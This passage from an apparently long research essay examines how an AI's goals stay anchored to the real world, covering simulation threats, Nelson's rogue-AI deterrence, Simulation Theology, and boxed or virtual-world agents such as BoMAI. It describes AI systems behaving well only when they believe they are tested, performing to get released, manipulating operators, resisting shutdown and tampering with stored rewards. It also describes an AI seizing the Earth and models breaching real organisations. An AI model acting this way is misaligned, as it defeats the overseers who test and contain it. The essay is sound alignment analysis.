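The string works as an address because even 100 random bits would have only about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of matching an unrelated string of the same length. The main argument for the approach is that a physicist and a machine with a stranger theory of matter could both find the string, as long as each could work out how to read the computer's memory. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, from the research group behind QACI, rejects goals that point at concepts inside an AI's model, because those concepts change as the AI learns. In the discussion of that essay, a defender of the scheme argues that pointing to pure information should depend less on physics than pointing to diamonds does. If the user wanted diamonds, the AI would pursue them without anyone having to define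 a diamond.

No computer could carry out the search as written. But *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that the formula only needs to identify the right values, because an advanced AI will build a good model of them anyway. In practice, the AI would act on its best guess about what the formula would return.

The randomness prevents accidental matches but not deliberate copying. Someone could fill the future with copies of the question and supply their own answers. Leake and Persson therefore have the formula prefer the matches that are closest in time, and they require the question to come before a second set of data that the designers record just before launch. They also require each genuine answer to carry a signature that people can compute and the AI cannot. They suggest, for example, using a signature that requires a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary ones. This is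 a demanding restriction for a system that might otherwise be able to design its own hardware. Copies inside simulations raise another problem, because the AI must decide which world is the actual one.

The scheme also has its own ontology, in which the world is a computation that passes from state to state and programs can extract data from those states. One critic in the discussion of Orthogonal's essay argues that any part of a system's ontology could drift, including its mathematics, and notes that people still disagree about the foundations of mathematics. The objection is correct in principle, but the concept of a string of bits is more likely than the concept of a tomato to survive a change in the agent's model of physics.

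For the greenhouse, the gardener would be the user. She never has to define a plant, because she scores actions and can give growing algae a low score. But she then has to judge the actions well. Wentworth finds that asking people to rank a machine's actions works only if they can foresee the results, have accurate models, and have concepts that cover what the machine is doing. A premodern thinker asked about genetic engineering might lack all three. QACI has a partial answer, because the gardener can write a formula that passes a new question to another version of the same interval. She could hand the problem on many times and learn some biology along the way. The AI would then be anchored to a conclusion that nobody has reached yet, which its designers could not check before launch.

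### Preferences without complete worlds

The formula for an anchored utility function gives a number to each complete history of the world, w. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that a rational agent needs no such numbers. He rejects a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that the possible worlds are physical configurations of the universe, that a utility function gives each of them a number, and that a program could compute that number to any desired accuracy. On this view, U₀ must include a way to identify the plants from a description of quarks or whatever else physics treats as basic. Demski says he has not seen anyone set out the whole view in writing, though he thinks many people assume a good part of it.

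Requiring that a program could compute the number rules out some goals that look harmless. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day and −10 if it never does. A program that reads through the history of the world will return 10 when it reaches the day the agent presses the button. If the agent never presses it, the program will keep reading forever and never return −10. The goal of never letting a greenhouse stand empty has a similar problem, since a program could detect failure but never confirm success.

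Demski turns to a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which Broome describes as "radically different" from the usual theory derived from Savage. It assigns values directly to events, such as "this pot holds a plant". Any event may leave some details open, so the agent never has to describe a whole world. Plants have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from experience. The values have to fit together in the following way. If X and Y cannot both happen, then

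U(X or Y) = (P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

An agent like this can handle the button. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to about −3.3. After three days, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility is about −7.8. The agent can see that pressing the button now, for a certain utility of 10, is better, without reading an infinite history.

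This changes what a designer can anchor. With no function over complete worlds to fix at time 0, the designer can fix only the values of some events and the rule that links them. Suppose that "this pot holds a plant" starts with a value of 1. After learning biology, the agent divides this event into "this pot holds a seedling", with 90% of the probability, and "this pot holds algae", with 10%. The rule requires that

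0.9 × U(seedling) + 0.1 × U(algae) = 1

Values of 1 and 1 satisfy this equation, as do 10/9 and 0, and 0 and 10. An agent with the last pair would care only about algae. The old event keeps its value in each case, so in one sense there is no crisis, but the anchor constrains only a weighted average of the two new values, and the agent could still choose a bad pair.

Demski's preferred version goes further and gives up the utility function entirely. It uses logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The agent keeps an estimate of utility and may revise it freely, as long as the revisions don't make it easy to exploit with bets it is bound to lose. He admits that if delay brought some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it soon. People might object strongly, and he leaves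 open how their feedback could correct this behavior. Because the agent has no fixed standard for judging the future, the feedback would have to provide the anchoring.

In a review posted beneath the essay, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that the ontology problem is real but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework gives at most a hint of a solution. It doesn't specify the language in which the agent states events, or how observations should change their values. She also isn't convinced that anyone needs utilities that no program can compute, and she doubts that valuing events makes such utilities manageable. In her counterexample, the button gets pressed on day n only if a randomly chosen program halts after n steps. A computer can work out the probability for any particular day, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is a version of Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

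Kosoy would keep the utility function and define it over the world as the designer describes it, in terms of plants or people. The agent would then learn physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave, so the two descriptions stay connected. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is one attempt to do this. It uses a different kind of expected value from the ordinary one, and she acknowledges that it has caveats. She says that someone who cares about people already has a model of what a person is, with many adjustable features, and that anything within the model's range counts as a person.

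This is the most promising treatment of the greenhouse case, because a utility function can separate plants from algae even where biology doesn't. The designer could describe plants by their leaves, stems and roots and leave out the algae, and later discoveries about genes would not change that distinction. The approach helps less with concepts, such as ghosts, that the new model contradicts rather than refines. Demski also doubts that people's values stay within one description of the world. He contrasts the outlook of classical economics with that of a hippie, and suggests that reconciling what the two value could take endless philosophical work. Kosoy would treat such cases as preferences that change over time, which an AI has to learn like any other fact about people. The gardener may be sure that algae don't count as plants but have no view about moss until some grows in the greenhouse.

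## Which world counts as actual if the agent may be simulated

An agent can know exactly what a plant is and still be unsure whether the plants in front of it count toward its utility. An anchored utility function is defined over histories of the world the agent is in. If a computer runs both the agent and its greenhouse, that world could be the simulated greenhouse or the one that contains the computer. This matters even if the greenhouse is real, because an agent that thinks it may be simulated can give in to threats from simulators who don't exist.

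### Three readings of "the actual world"

On a causal reading, the actual world is whatever causes the agent's observations. On a lowest-level reading, it is the unsimulated world that runs any simulations there are. On a structural reading, every world with the right structure counts as actual, regardless of what runs it. If there are no simulations, the same plants count as actual on all three readings.

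Hilary Putnam's brain in a vat, from 1981, is the usual test case. A scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat and connects it to a computer, which supplies the signals that a normal brain would get from its body. Putnam held that a word refers to something only if the speaker has the right kind of causal contact with it. A brain that has always been in the vat has had contact with computer processes but never with trees, so it can't mean by "tree" what people outside mean. Its thought "I am a brain in a vat" can't be true either, because its words don't refer to the brain and the vat in the laboratory.

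Putnam's argument favours the causal reading. If the greenhouse agent has always been in a simulation, its concept of a plant comes from simulated plants and refers to them. If its designers live in the same simulation, the word they used when they wrote U₀ also refers to simulated plants. If the designers are outside, they may have meant the tomatoes in their own garden, and an agent that follows Yudkowsky's external reference would care about those.

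Which world a person's beliefs are about can also depend on when the person entered the simulation. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2003) imagines that someone connected him to a simulation yesterday and that he now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because his idea of the city is still "anchored" to the one outside the simulation. If he had been in the simulation all his life, the same belief would be about the simulated city and could be true.

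A designer who adopts the causal reading has to specify which observations count. If the actual world were whatever causes the agent's observations at each moment, the agent could connect its camera to a simulated greenhouse and the 1,000 plants there would begin to count, which would make Plan C attractive again. Defining the actual world as whatever caused the agent's observations up to time 0 prevents this, but it creates a problem for agents that developers train in simulations and then release. Such an agent might still care about the plants in its training program after it moves to a real greenhouse. Chalmers's two cases, a day and a lifetime, leave open how long an agent must spend in a new world before its concepts refer to the things there.

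A different problem for the lowest-level reading is that a simulated agent's words may refer only to simulated things, which would prevent it from having a goal about the world outside. Chalmers argues that only some words are limited in this way. What "brain" and "water" refer to depends on what the speaker has been in contact with, but "computer simulation of a world" is generic, so someone in a simulation can correctly think that they are in one. A designer can therefore write "outside any simulation" into U₀, and the phrase will mean the same to a simulated agent as to a real one. But "plant" will mean something different to an agent that has always been simulated, so for that agent "plants outside any simulation" may describe nothing.

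Chalmers also thinks that "friend" and "action" keep their meaning from one world to another. So even an agent that knows it is real, if its goal is to create friendships, could count those between conscious beings in a simulation, though it would not count simulated tomatoes as tomatoes. A designer who wants the agent to count only friendships in this world has to specify that in the goal.

### Virtual plants as real plants

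Chalmers argues that a brain that has always been in a vat is not massively deluded, though most people would say it is. In his view, the hypothesis of a lifelong simulation is equivalent to three claims combined: computation underlies physics, beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and our minds are also outside that world but interact with it. If all three are true, tables still exist, and they consist of bits much as we ordinarily take them to consist of atoms.

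Chalmers uses two principles to answer the objection that a simulation of a plant is not a plant. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physical space and time could turn out to underlie real physical processes. Such a computation would need an element for every particle, and each element would have to change as its particle changes. The second is that it doesn't matter what carries out the computation, or whether anyone meant it as a simulation.

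An agent that accepted this view and then found out that it had always been simulated would keep tending its seedlings. The discovery would be like learning that plants are made of cells. It would be easier to accept than the discovery of algae, because every seedling would still be there and none of the borderline cases would have changed.

The argument gives a real agent no reason to choose plan C. Chalmers adds the condition that the computation must have the right causal connection to the speaker's experiences. He says that an isolated simulation with nobody connected to it is just a simulation. From outside, virtual hands exist in the computer but are not hands. For a word like "plant", his view is therefore closer to the causal reading than to the structural one.

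The structural reading drops that condition and counts plants in every suitable world, which makes a simulated greenhouse valuable to a real agent. How much this matters depends on how much structure the designer requires. A program that only records whether each of 1,000 plants is thriving has far fewer elements than the plants have particles, so U₀ could give it no value. A simulation that met Chalmers's standard would take vastly more computing than tending 100 seedlings, so it would no longer be an easy substitute. An agent with enormous computing power might still prefer it.

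| Reading of "the actual world" | What counts for an agent that has always been simulated | What counts for an agent moved into a simulation yesterday | What counts for a real agent considering plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, judged at each moment | Simulated plants | Simulated plants | Real plants, until it connects itself to the simulation |
| Causal, fixed at time 0 | Simulated plants | Real plants | Real plants |
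| Lowest-level | Nothing around it | Real plants | Real plants |
| Structural | Plants in both worlds | Plants in both worlds | Plants in both worlds |

The last row assumes that the simulation is detailed enough to qualify.

Philosophers still dispute whether objects in a simulation would be real in the way Chalmers claims. Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke both deny it, and Peacocke also holds that we can know we are not in a simulation. Chalmers (2024) replies to them in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. A designer doesn't need to wait for this dispute to be settled, because an agent can accept that virtual objects are real and still want physical ones. A gardener, for example, can agree that virtual tomatoes are real virtual objects and still want tomatoes she can eat. Chalmers's further thesis, that people can live a good life in a simulation, bears more directly on U₀ because it is about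 value. If it is right, an agent that gives simulated people no weight ignores lives that matter.

### Threats from supposed simulators

Suppose the agent hears that it is in a simulation and that its simulators will punish it for a certain action. Taking the action gains 1 if the world is real and costs 10 if it is simulated. Complying is worth 0 in either case, and the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. If it weights both worlds equally, defying the simulators is worth

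0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5

so it complies. If it counts only the lowest-level world, the second term disappears, defying them is worth +0.5, and it defies them.

The threat can work even if the agent gives being simulated a lower, more realistic probability than 50%. An agent that gives outcomes in both worlds equal weight complies whenever it thinks the chance of being simulated is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the threatened loss is 1,000 instead of 10, a chance of 0.1% is enough. This holds even if nobody would carry out the punishment or the supposed punisher doesn't exist.

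Philosophers disagree about what probability an agent should assign to being simulated. Chalmers takes the possibility seriously, partly because Nick Bostrom argues that future technology may produce far more simulated beings than unsimulated ones. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, argues against taking it seriously at all. An agent that agreed with Godfrey-Smith would be hard to threaten, but a designer can't count on a capable agent agreeing with him. Bostrom uses the term "anthropic capture" for the way an AI's belief that it may be simulated could give its supposed simulators influence over it.

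In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga described the same sort of threat against a human villain. Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him, with the same experiences, and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell which of the two he is. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, but admits he is "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Rolf Nelson, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), guesses that Elga himself would not really give in, but offers no argument against the reasoning.

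Counting only the lowest-level world as actual blocks this reasoning, but it also means that an agent in a simulation cares about nothing around it. Most of its behaviour would not reveal this, because the agent acts for the case where it is real as long as it thinks that case is possible. An agent 99% sure that it is simulated would still water its seedlings. But suppose it could save the lives of 1,000 simulated people by doing something that would kill one seedling if the world were real. It would refuse, because the people count for nothing and the seedling has a 1% chance of counting.

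The lowest-level reading doesn't block every threat either. The punishment in the example falls on things inside the simulation. If the simulators instead threatened to destroy 10 real plants in their own world, they would be threatening something the agent values, and the calculation would again come to −4.5. They would have to convince the agent that they have real plants to destroy, and that the agent's word "plant" applies to those plants.

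### Using the threat to deter a dangerous AI

In 2007, Nelson proposed turning this weakness to people's advantage. He imagined that by 2040 people will have built either a friendly AI or, by accident, a rogue one whose only goal is to work out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computers for the purpose. Someone alive in 2007 can make a public promise about what to do if the friendly AI comes first:

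1. Have the friendly AI create a copy of the rogue AI, with the same goals, beliefs and observations.
2. Run the copy until it believes that it is about to destroy humanity.
3. If it goes ahead, switch it off before it can calculate C.
4. If it relents, let it finish C by some harmless method.

A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure it wasn't the copy, and might relent too. In Nelson's second version, the friendly AI works out which promise would have been most effective, and people act as though they had made that one.

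The plan relies on the rogue AI having a modest goal. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of finishing C if it is real and takes over the Earth, and a 99% chance if it relents. If s is the probability that it is the copy, taking over is better only when 0.999 × (1 − s) > 0.99, so the AI relents once s is above about 0.9%. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would lose nearly everything by relenting, so it would relent only if it were almost certain that it was the copy.

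The example is also convenient because if the copy works out C, a physical computer in the lowest-level world has worked out C too. The AI would therefore care about the threat even if it counted only the lowest-level world, whereas an agent that wanted plants would not.

Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, lists what might make an AI immune. It might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, reason badly about them, or hold as an axiom, given by its makers or by evolution, that its world is not a simulation. It might make many simulated copies of itself. Its goals might also refer to things "outside any simulation", as U₀ does on the lowest-level reading. Nelson calls an AI irrational if it is immune because of haste, bad reasoning or an axiom, since AIs in its position would on average achieve more by accepting that they might be simulated. He doesn't say this of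 an AI whose goals exclude simulated things.

Michael Vassar added on the list that the AI might have reason to think it was in some other kind of simulation, where friendly behaviour isn't rewarded. He also doubted that people could commit themselves to running the copies after they had won. Another reader of Nelson's proposal suggested that, before looking at the outside world, the rogue AI would alter itself so that it couldn't understand such threats. This helps the AI only if the people who promised to run the copies would notice the alteration and give up. If they punish the copy anyway, the AI has the same odds as if it had openly defied them.

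Nelson thought the attempt had a small but not negligible chance of success and might be worthwhile given what is at stake. The proposal is awkward for a designer who hopes to build an anchored agent, because the features that protect a well-designed agent from imaginary simulators would also keep Nelson's proposal from working on a badly designed one.

### Giving simulated worlds less weight

One compromise is to give simulated outcomes less weight than real ones. In the discussion of Nelson's idea, one reader described an agent that maximises real utility plus 0.001 times simulated utility. In the threat case, defying the simulators is worth 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495 to this agent, so it defies them. It would comply only if it were more than 99% sure of being simulated.

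An agent that multiplies utility in simulated worlds by 0.001 still behaves sensibly when it knows it is in a simulation, unlike an agent that gives those worlds no weight. The same factor applies to all its options, so their ranking doesn't change. The discount matters only when the agent has to trade a gain in the real world against a loss in a simulated one. However, a bigger threat can cancel the discount. If the simulators threaten a loss of 10,000 instead of 10, defying them is worth −4.5 again. The rule therefore needs a limit on how large a gain or loss the utility function can assign.

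Armstrong reached a similar rule while studying agents that might bargain with beings they can never meet. He calls simulators who could reward or punish an agent the "lords of the Matrix". He first suggests writing physics into the goal, so that the agent values human flourishing only in a universe whose physics is close to the physics we know, with a limit on how fast information can travel and a future of at least a set number of trillion years. This is a structural reading with a demanding standard. Armstrong accepts that a simulation could meet it, and thinks the people in it would matter morally as much as anyone.

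An agent with this goal would be helpless in a world that broke the rules. If the voice of God boomed from every electron in the universe, the agent would put it down to an unlikely quantum fluke, since no other explanation would leave it anything to work for. Armstrong therefore replaces the sharp standard with a factor r(w), which is close to 1 for realistic worlds and much lower for miraculous or plainly simulated ones. The agent maximises the sum of

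P(w) × r(w) × U(w)

over possible worlds w. He recommends a utility function with an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, for the reason already given.

In this formula, r(w) could be part of either the utility or the probability. As long as the agent's actions can't change r(w), it makes the same choices as an agent that values all worlds equally but thinks unrealistic ones less likely. If r is 0.001 for simulated worlds and the agent gives even odds to being simulated, it acts like an agent that puts the chance at 1 in 1,001. So the axiom that Nelson calls irrational can produce the same behaviour as the goal that he doesn't. The two agents would still answer differently if asked whether they might be in a simulation. For an anchored agent, it is better to put r(w) in the utility, because the agent's beliefs can then follow the evidence.

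Armstrong concedes that anything that stops an agent from acting as if it were simulated does harm if it really is. He also warns that ordinary events must not shift the balance between realistic and simulated worlds by much, or a run of odd coincidences could make the agent start working for whoever it thinks is simulating it. If simulators ran a full physics and never interfered visibly, the agent would have no reason to apply a low r(w) to their world.

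### Teaching an AI that it is simulated

Some people would rather encourage an AI to believe it may be simulated than guard against that belief. *Message to Any Future AI*, written partly for an AI to read, argues that its reader is probably in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, built to test whether the AI is benevolent towards humans. It uses Nelson's idea to support this argument.

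In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) goes further by proposing to train AI systems in a complete worldview, which he calls Simulation Theology. In this worldview, a being called the Higher-Level Optimizer runs our universe to train humanity for work in its own world, much as engineers train robots in simulations. Every human life supplies training data. An AI that killed people or kept them in pleasant virtual worlds would spoil the data, and the Optimizer might intervene or shut down the simulation, with the AI inside it. The AI could not take humanity's place, because only human lives contribute to the training. It also could not safely exploit the Optimizer's goals, because it would not know exactly what they were.

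Habdank claims that an AI that believed this worldview might deceive people less, and that researchers can test this by comparing AIs trained with and without it. He doesn't claim that any of it is true. He reports no results, but he proposes to start by fine-tuning existing models, then look for the beliefs inside them, then add the worldview to the written principles that some developers train their models on, and finally include it in a model's earliest training.

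Habdank is optimistic because, he writes, belief in an all-seeing God greatly reduces antisocial behaviour among people with psychopathic traits. He cites a 2007 experiment by Shariff and Norenzayan in which reminders of God made people more generous in an anonymous economic game. This is indirect evidence about psychopathic people, and even less direct evidence about machines. Habdank acknowledges that an AI could pretend to believe, and that a superintelligent one might reject the worldview for something simpler or find loopholes.

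An anchored agent has a worse problem. If its utility function counts only the lowest-level world, convincing it that everyone around it is simulated removes its reason to care about them. An agent that valued people in any sufficiently detailed world would care about them without the threat. The worldview could also lead the agent to treat lucky coincidences as signs of the Optimizer's help, which would distort the world model it relies on to find out how people are doing. Anyone who convinced the agent that they were the Optimizer could also give it orders.

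Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*. They are responding to a plan they have heard from AI researchers, which is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat until it can't be sure, on reaching the real world, that it has got there. They think the AI could be sure, because the real world would be the first place it had seen that could explain its origins, with simple laws of physics, evolved primates and far more computing power than the AI needs. The real world would also respond in ways nobody could fake. If a superintelligent AI made a clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades made with human intelligence might follow within a day, and the AI's developers could not invent those.

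This is a strong objection to nested simulations that today's developers might build. It is weaker against a simulation run by beings with far greater resources, which could contain evolved primates and a stock market of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that even if the AI thinks there may be powerful simulators, it has no particular reason to think they want it to be kind to humans. The simulators might just as easily object if it spared humans.

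The threat case shows why this second point matters. Keep the chance of a simulation at one half, but suppose that simulators who punish defiance by 10 and simulators who punish compliance by 10 are equally likely. Defying is now worth 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, and complying is worth −2.5. The threats cancel, and the agent does what it would do if it knew it was in the real world. For the threat to work, simulators who punish defiance have to be at least 5 percentage points more likely than simulators who punish compliance. Nelson's promise is meant to create that difference by giving the AI a particular reason to expect simulators who reward mercy. Simulation Theology relies on training to create it, but an AI that looked for evidence of the Optimizer would find none.

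### Models that notice tests

Current language models already form views about whether their surroundings are artificial. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that explicit references to being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in a model's reasoning during one training run. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a finding by the evaluator METR that GPT-5 sometimes reasons about being tested and changes its approach to suit the kind of test. Counts of explicit references may miss a model that notices a test without mentioning it.

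Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that models misbehaved covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. This gives Habdank's proposal some support, since it suggests that a model's beliefs about its situation can restrain it. But it also suggests that the restraint lasts only as long as the belief. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being watched, its developers learn little about how it will behave when it thinks it isn't.

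An agent that counts only the lowest-level world would be easier to test if nothing it did in a simulated greenhouse could affect the world outside. The simulated case would then add the same amount to the value of every plan, so the agent would choose as if it were certain that the greenhouse was real, even if it suspected a test. In practice, developers use test results to decide whether to release the agent. If release would allow it to raise more real plants, it has a reason to give whatever performance will get it released.

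The reverse mistake is to take something real for part of a test. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so a system that a model encounters during a test may be real. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a target is simulated, and that attacking it gains 1 if it is simulated but does harm of 10 if it is real. If the agent values simulated and real outcomes equally, the attack has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the agent attacks. If it values only outcomes in the lowest-level world, and success in the test gains nothing there, the expected value is −0.5, so it leaves the target alone.

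## Designing an agent to care only about a virtual world

An anchored agent should resist the temptation of a simulated greenhouse. Some researchers have instead proposed designing an agent to care only about the simulation. An agent that cared only about virtual plants might leave the real world, and the people in it, alone.

### The case against anchoring to the actual world

The argument runs:

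1. An agent with goals in our world has reasons to gain resources there and to resist people who might stop it.
2. An agent whose goals lie wholly inside a simulation has fewer such reasons.
3. Those reasons are the main source of danger from a capable agent.

It follows that the second agent is safer.

The first premise is the least disputed. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) summarises Omohundro's version of it, which is that an agent will probably seek power whatever its goal is, because power makes almost any goal easier to reach. The premise is weaker for modest goals. An agent that wants 80 living seedlings in one greenhouse has little use for a second greenhouse, but it still has a reason to stop anyone from switching the agent off.

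The second premise depends on how the designer defines the virtual goal, because every simulation runs on a computer in our world. One forum commenter pointed out that an agent wanting virtual paperclips could do best by turning the universe into computers and copying paperclips directly into memory.

| What the agent values | Acquiring more computers | Writing plants directly into memory | Guarding the off switch |
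|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual plants on any computer | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Virtual plants on this computer | May help | Helps | Helps |
| Plants in world W, as its rules and starting state define it | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

The last row treats W as a mathematical object. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from a given position, and stealing the board doesn't change that. Similarly, W's rules determine what an action leads to in W, and the people running the simulation only compute the answer. An agent that tricked them into giving it more memory could change their copy of W, but not W itself.

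A virtual goal therefore needs an anchor as much as a real one does, and only the last row supports the second premise. As with the plants and the gauge, a designer who trains an agent would struggle to tell whether it had learned the goal in the second row or the third, because the two goals agree as long as the computer runs correctly.

The third premise leaves out harm that the agent has no motive to cause. People run simulations to use the results, and a plan that works in W may do damage outside it.

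### Shutting down when outsiders interfere

Stuart Armstrong developed the idea in a series of posts in 2015. His virtual world, W, is deterministic and turn-based, and it contains the agent. A wider set of worlds, W′, follows the same rules but allows random disturbances. To someone inside the virtual world, interference by people outside would look like these disturbances. The agent should work while it believes it is in W, and shut itself down once W′ becomes likely.

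He proves that suitable rewards can produce this behaviour. Let γ be the agent's discount factor for each further turn, and let f(x) = (1 − x)/x, the odds against something with probability x. Choose two probabilities, q and p, with q below p. If

f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γ

then there are rewards for which the agent shuts down whenever it thinks W′ more likely than p, and never shuts down while it thinks W′ less likely than q.

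If γ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, then f(p) is 2/3 and f(q) is 9. Their ratio, 0.074, is below the limit of 0.1. Suppose the agent earns between 0.9 and 1 for each turn of virtual work, and earns 80 for shutting down if it is in W′ but nothing if it is in W.

| Probability of W′ | Shut down now | Keep working |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 80 = **48** | At most 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 × 80) + 0.4 × 10 = 47.8 |
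| 0.1 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | At least 0.9 × 10 = **9** |

The first row assumes the best case for waiting, in which the agent earns 1 this turn and then learns for certain which world it is in. If it is in W′, it shuts down a turn late. If it is in W, it earns 1 a turn forever, or 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 after discounting. Shutting down still has the higher value. The second row assumes the worst case for waiting, in which the agent never learns more and earns only 0.9 a turn. Working still has the higher value.

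Armstrong's printed proof leaves out what the agent earns in W′ before it shuts down. With those earnings restored, and with a for the lowest reward per turn, the shutdown reward R′ must satisfy

1/(1 − γ) + f(p)/(1 − γ)² < R′ < a × (1 + f(q))/(1 − γ)

In the example, R′ must lie between 76.7 and 90, whereas the printed bounds give 66.7 and 81. The correction doesn't affect the theorem, because in both versions a valid R′ exists for some a below 1 exactly when f(p)/f(q) is less than 1 − γ.

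A useful side effect of the shutdown reward's size is that an agent certain it is in W′ has no reason to bargain with outsiders. It can get 80 at once, while outsiders could give it at most 10 in total inside the simulation.

A more patient agent is harder to control. With p at 0.6, q can be as high as 0.43 if γ is 0.5, but only 0.13 if γ is 0.9 and 0.015 if γ is 0.99. The theorem doesn't determine what the agent does when the probability is between q and p. Designers can narrow this gap by requiring the probability to stay high or low for n turns in a row, which raises the limit to 1 − γⁿ. With γ = 0.9 and two turns, q can reach 0.22.

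The theorem also allows an agent to search for outsiders. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in W′, and can settle the question by spending one turn on an investigation that cuts that turn's reward from 1 to 0.9. Investigating has an expected value of 0.01 × (0.9 + 72) + 0.99 × (0.9 + 9) = 10.53, while ignoring the question is worth at most 10. The agent therefore has an incentive to find out whether we exist, even though it was designed to care only about the virtual world. If it finds us, it shuts down, so the main harm is lost work, unless the investigation itself interferes with the computer.

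### Turning down help from outside

Armstrong later put the two hypotheses in terms of the program that runs the agent. Sealed boxes are only approximately sealed, because our knowledge of physics is incomplete, but the rules of a virtual machine hold exactly inside it as long as the computer works. The agent therefore compares the hypothesis that the rules always hold with the hypothesis that bits sometimes flip at random. If it finds it has abilities the rules can't explain, it should suspect interference and press its shutdown button.

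He also describes a failed attempt to design an agent that knew about our world and ignored it. He gave the agent the goal of finding the best action that "machine A" could compute, and told it that it was machine A. Such an agent wouldn't modify itself, because it would then no longer be machine A. But for the same reason it would try to prevent others from modifying it, which is a goal in our world, and it might devote part of itself to manipulating people for that purpose.

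Armstrong (2015), in *How the virtual AI controls itself*, sketches an agent that would refuse outside help. The virtual world V takes a single string as input. The program searches for a string for which it can prove two things: that the string will raise the expected utility in V above a threshold, and that this same program, on this virtual machine with this much memory, would return it. If it can't find one, it returns nothing. Outsiders can't tempt it by altering V, because the utility refers to the unaltered V. If they give it more memory, it becomes a different program and its proof no longer applies. Armstrong says the design seems to reject small offers of extra resources and to be indifferent to large ones. The design therefore protects weakly against large offers, which the agent has no reason to refuse.

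None of this limits what the agent will do inside its own world. *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, a forum post with a similar setup, describes a computer inside a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules). The post gives the computer goals such as filling a finite universe with as many copies as possible of one stable pattern. The computer would take itself apart for materials if that helped, and build sensors if it needed them, even though it was given none. Armstrong therefore advises designers to leave human-like minds out of the virtual world, partly because the agent might learn to manipulate them.

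### Caring only until a deadline

A deadline can partly replace a virtual world. In *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, Armstrong suggests physically confining the agent until time T and rewarding it only for what happens before T. People switch it off at T and read its output afterwards. To reinforce this, the designer can set up a chance event that would erase the output, and multiply the agent's utility by 1 if the event happens and by 0 if it doesn't. The agent then cares only about cases where nobody reads its output, so it gains nothing by writing something manipulative.

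Armstrong admits that this works only if the assumptions hold perfectly. Suppose two outputs both earn 50 before T, but one also contains a message that would persuade readers to do something worth 10 to the agent after T. An agent with no interest in later events is indifferent between the outputs, but one that gives those events even a thousandth of their full value gains 0.01 from the message and so includes it. A designer can reduce this risk by shortening the output, erasing the record of the agent's work, or choosing rewards so that working out a manipulation uses up effort the agent needs for its task. People also mustn't watch the agent before T, because what it shows them could change how they treat it while it still cares what happens.

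Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* proposes testing agents before release in a simulation with a deadline. One program first learns a model of the real world by observing what many separate, human-level AI systems do and what results, because letting the program itself act would be unsafe. The agent being tested then runs inside the learned model. Its utility depends on simulated events and is zero after the simulation ends.

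The simulations show the future that the agent expects to bring about, which needn't be an accurate prediction. A designer who had defined "plant" badly could see the greenhouse fill with weeds. The last part of each run is unreliable, because an agent with nothing to gain afterwards may behave differently from one that carries on, so Hibbard sets the end well beyond the period the designer wants to study.

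Hibbard's main worry about the agent is bribery. If the model includes the people running the test, the agent might offer to act for them in the real world in exchange for changes to its simulation. Nobody looks at a run until it has finished, so the agent can't benefit from any offer it makes. Simulations also shouldn't run at the same time, since the agents might communicate through their users. Hibbard doesn't claim to have settled these questions completely, and he thinks the greatest risk is that the users themselves will be tempted to modify the system to act on their behalf.

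### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues give the agent a goal that concerns our world, but only a small part of it and only for a limited time. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The agent cares only about rewards in the current session, called an episode. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

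So if BoMAI expects to score 0.8 per step and persuades the operator to leave with 40 steps to go, it loses an expected 32 points. Anything it caused outside the room would come too late to raise its score. It could still gain by pressuring the operator, who is in the room with it, but it would have no reason to seek power outside.

The design has a gap that a causal diagram does not show. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, and BoMAI might consider whether an operator who had left the room could start a process that changed them. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, a model that treats the stored number as the reward fits the evidence as well as one that treats the operator's decision as the reward.

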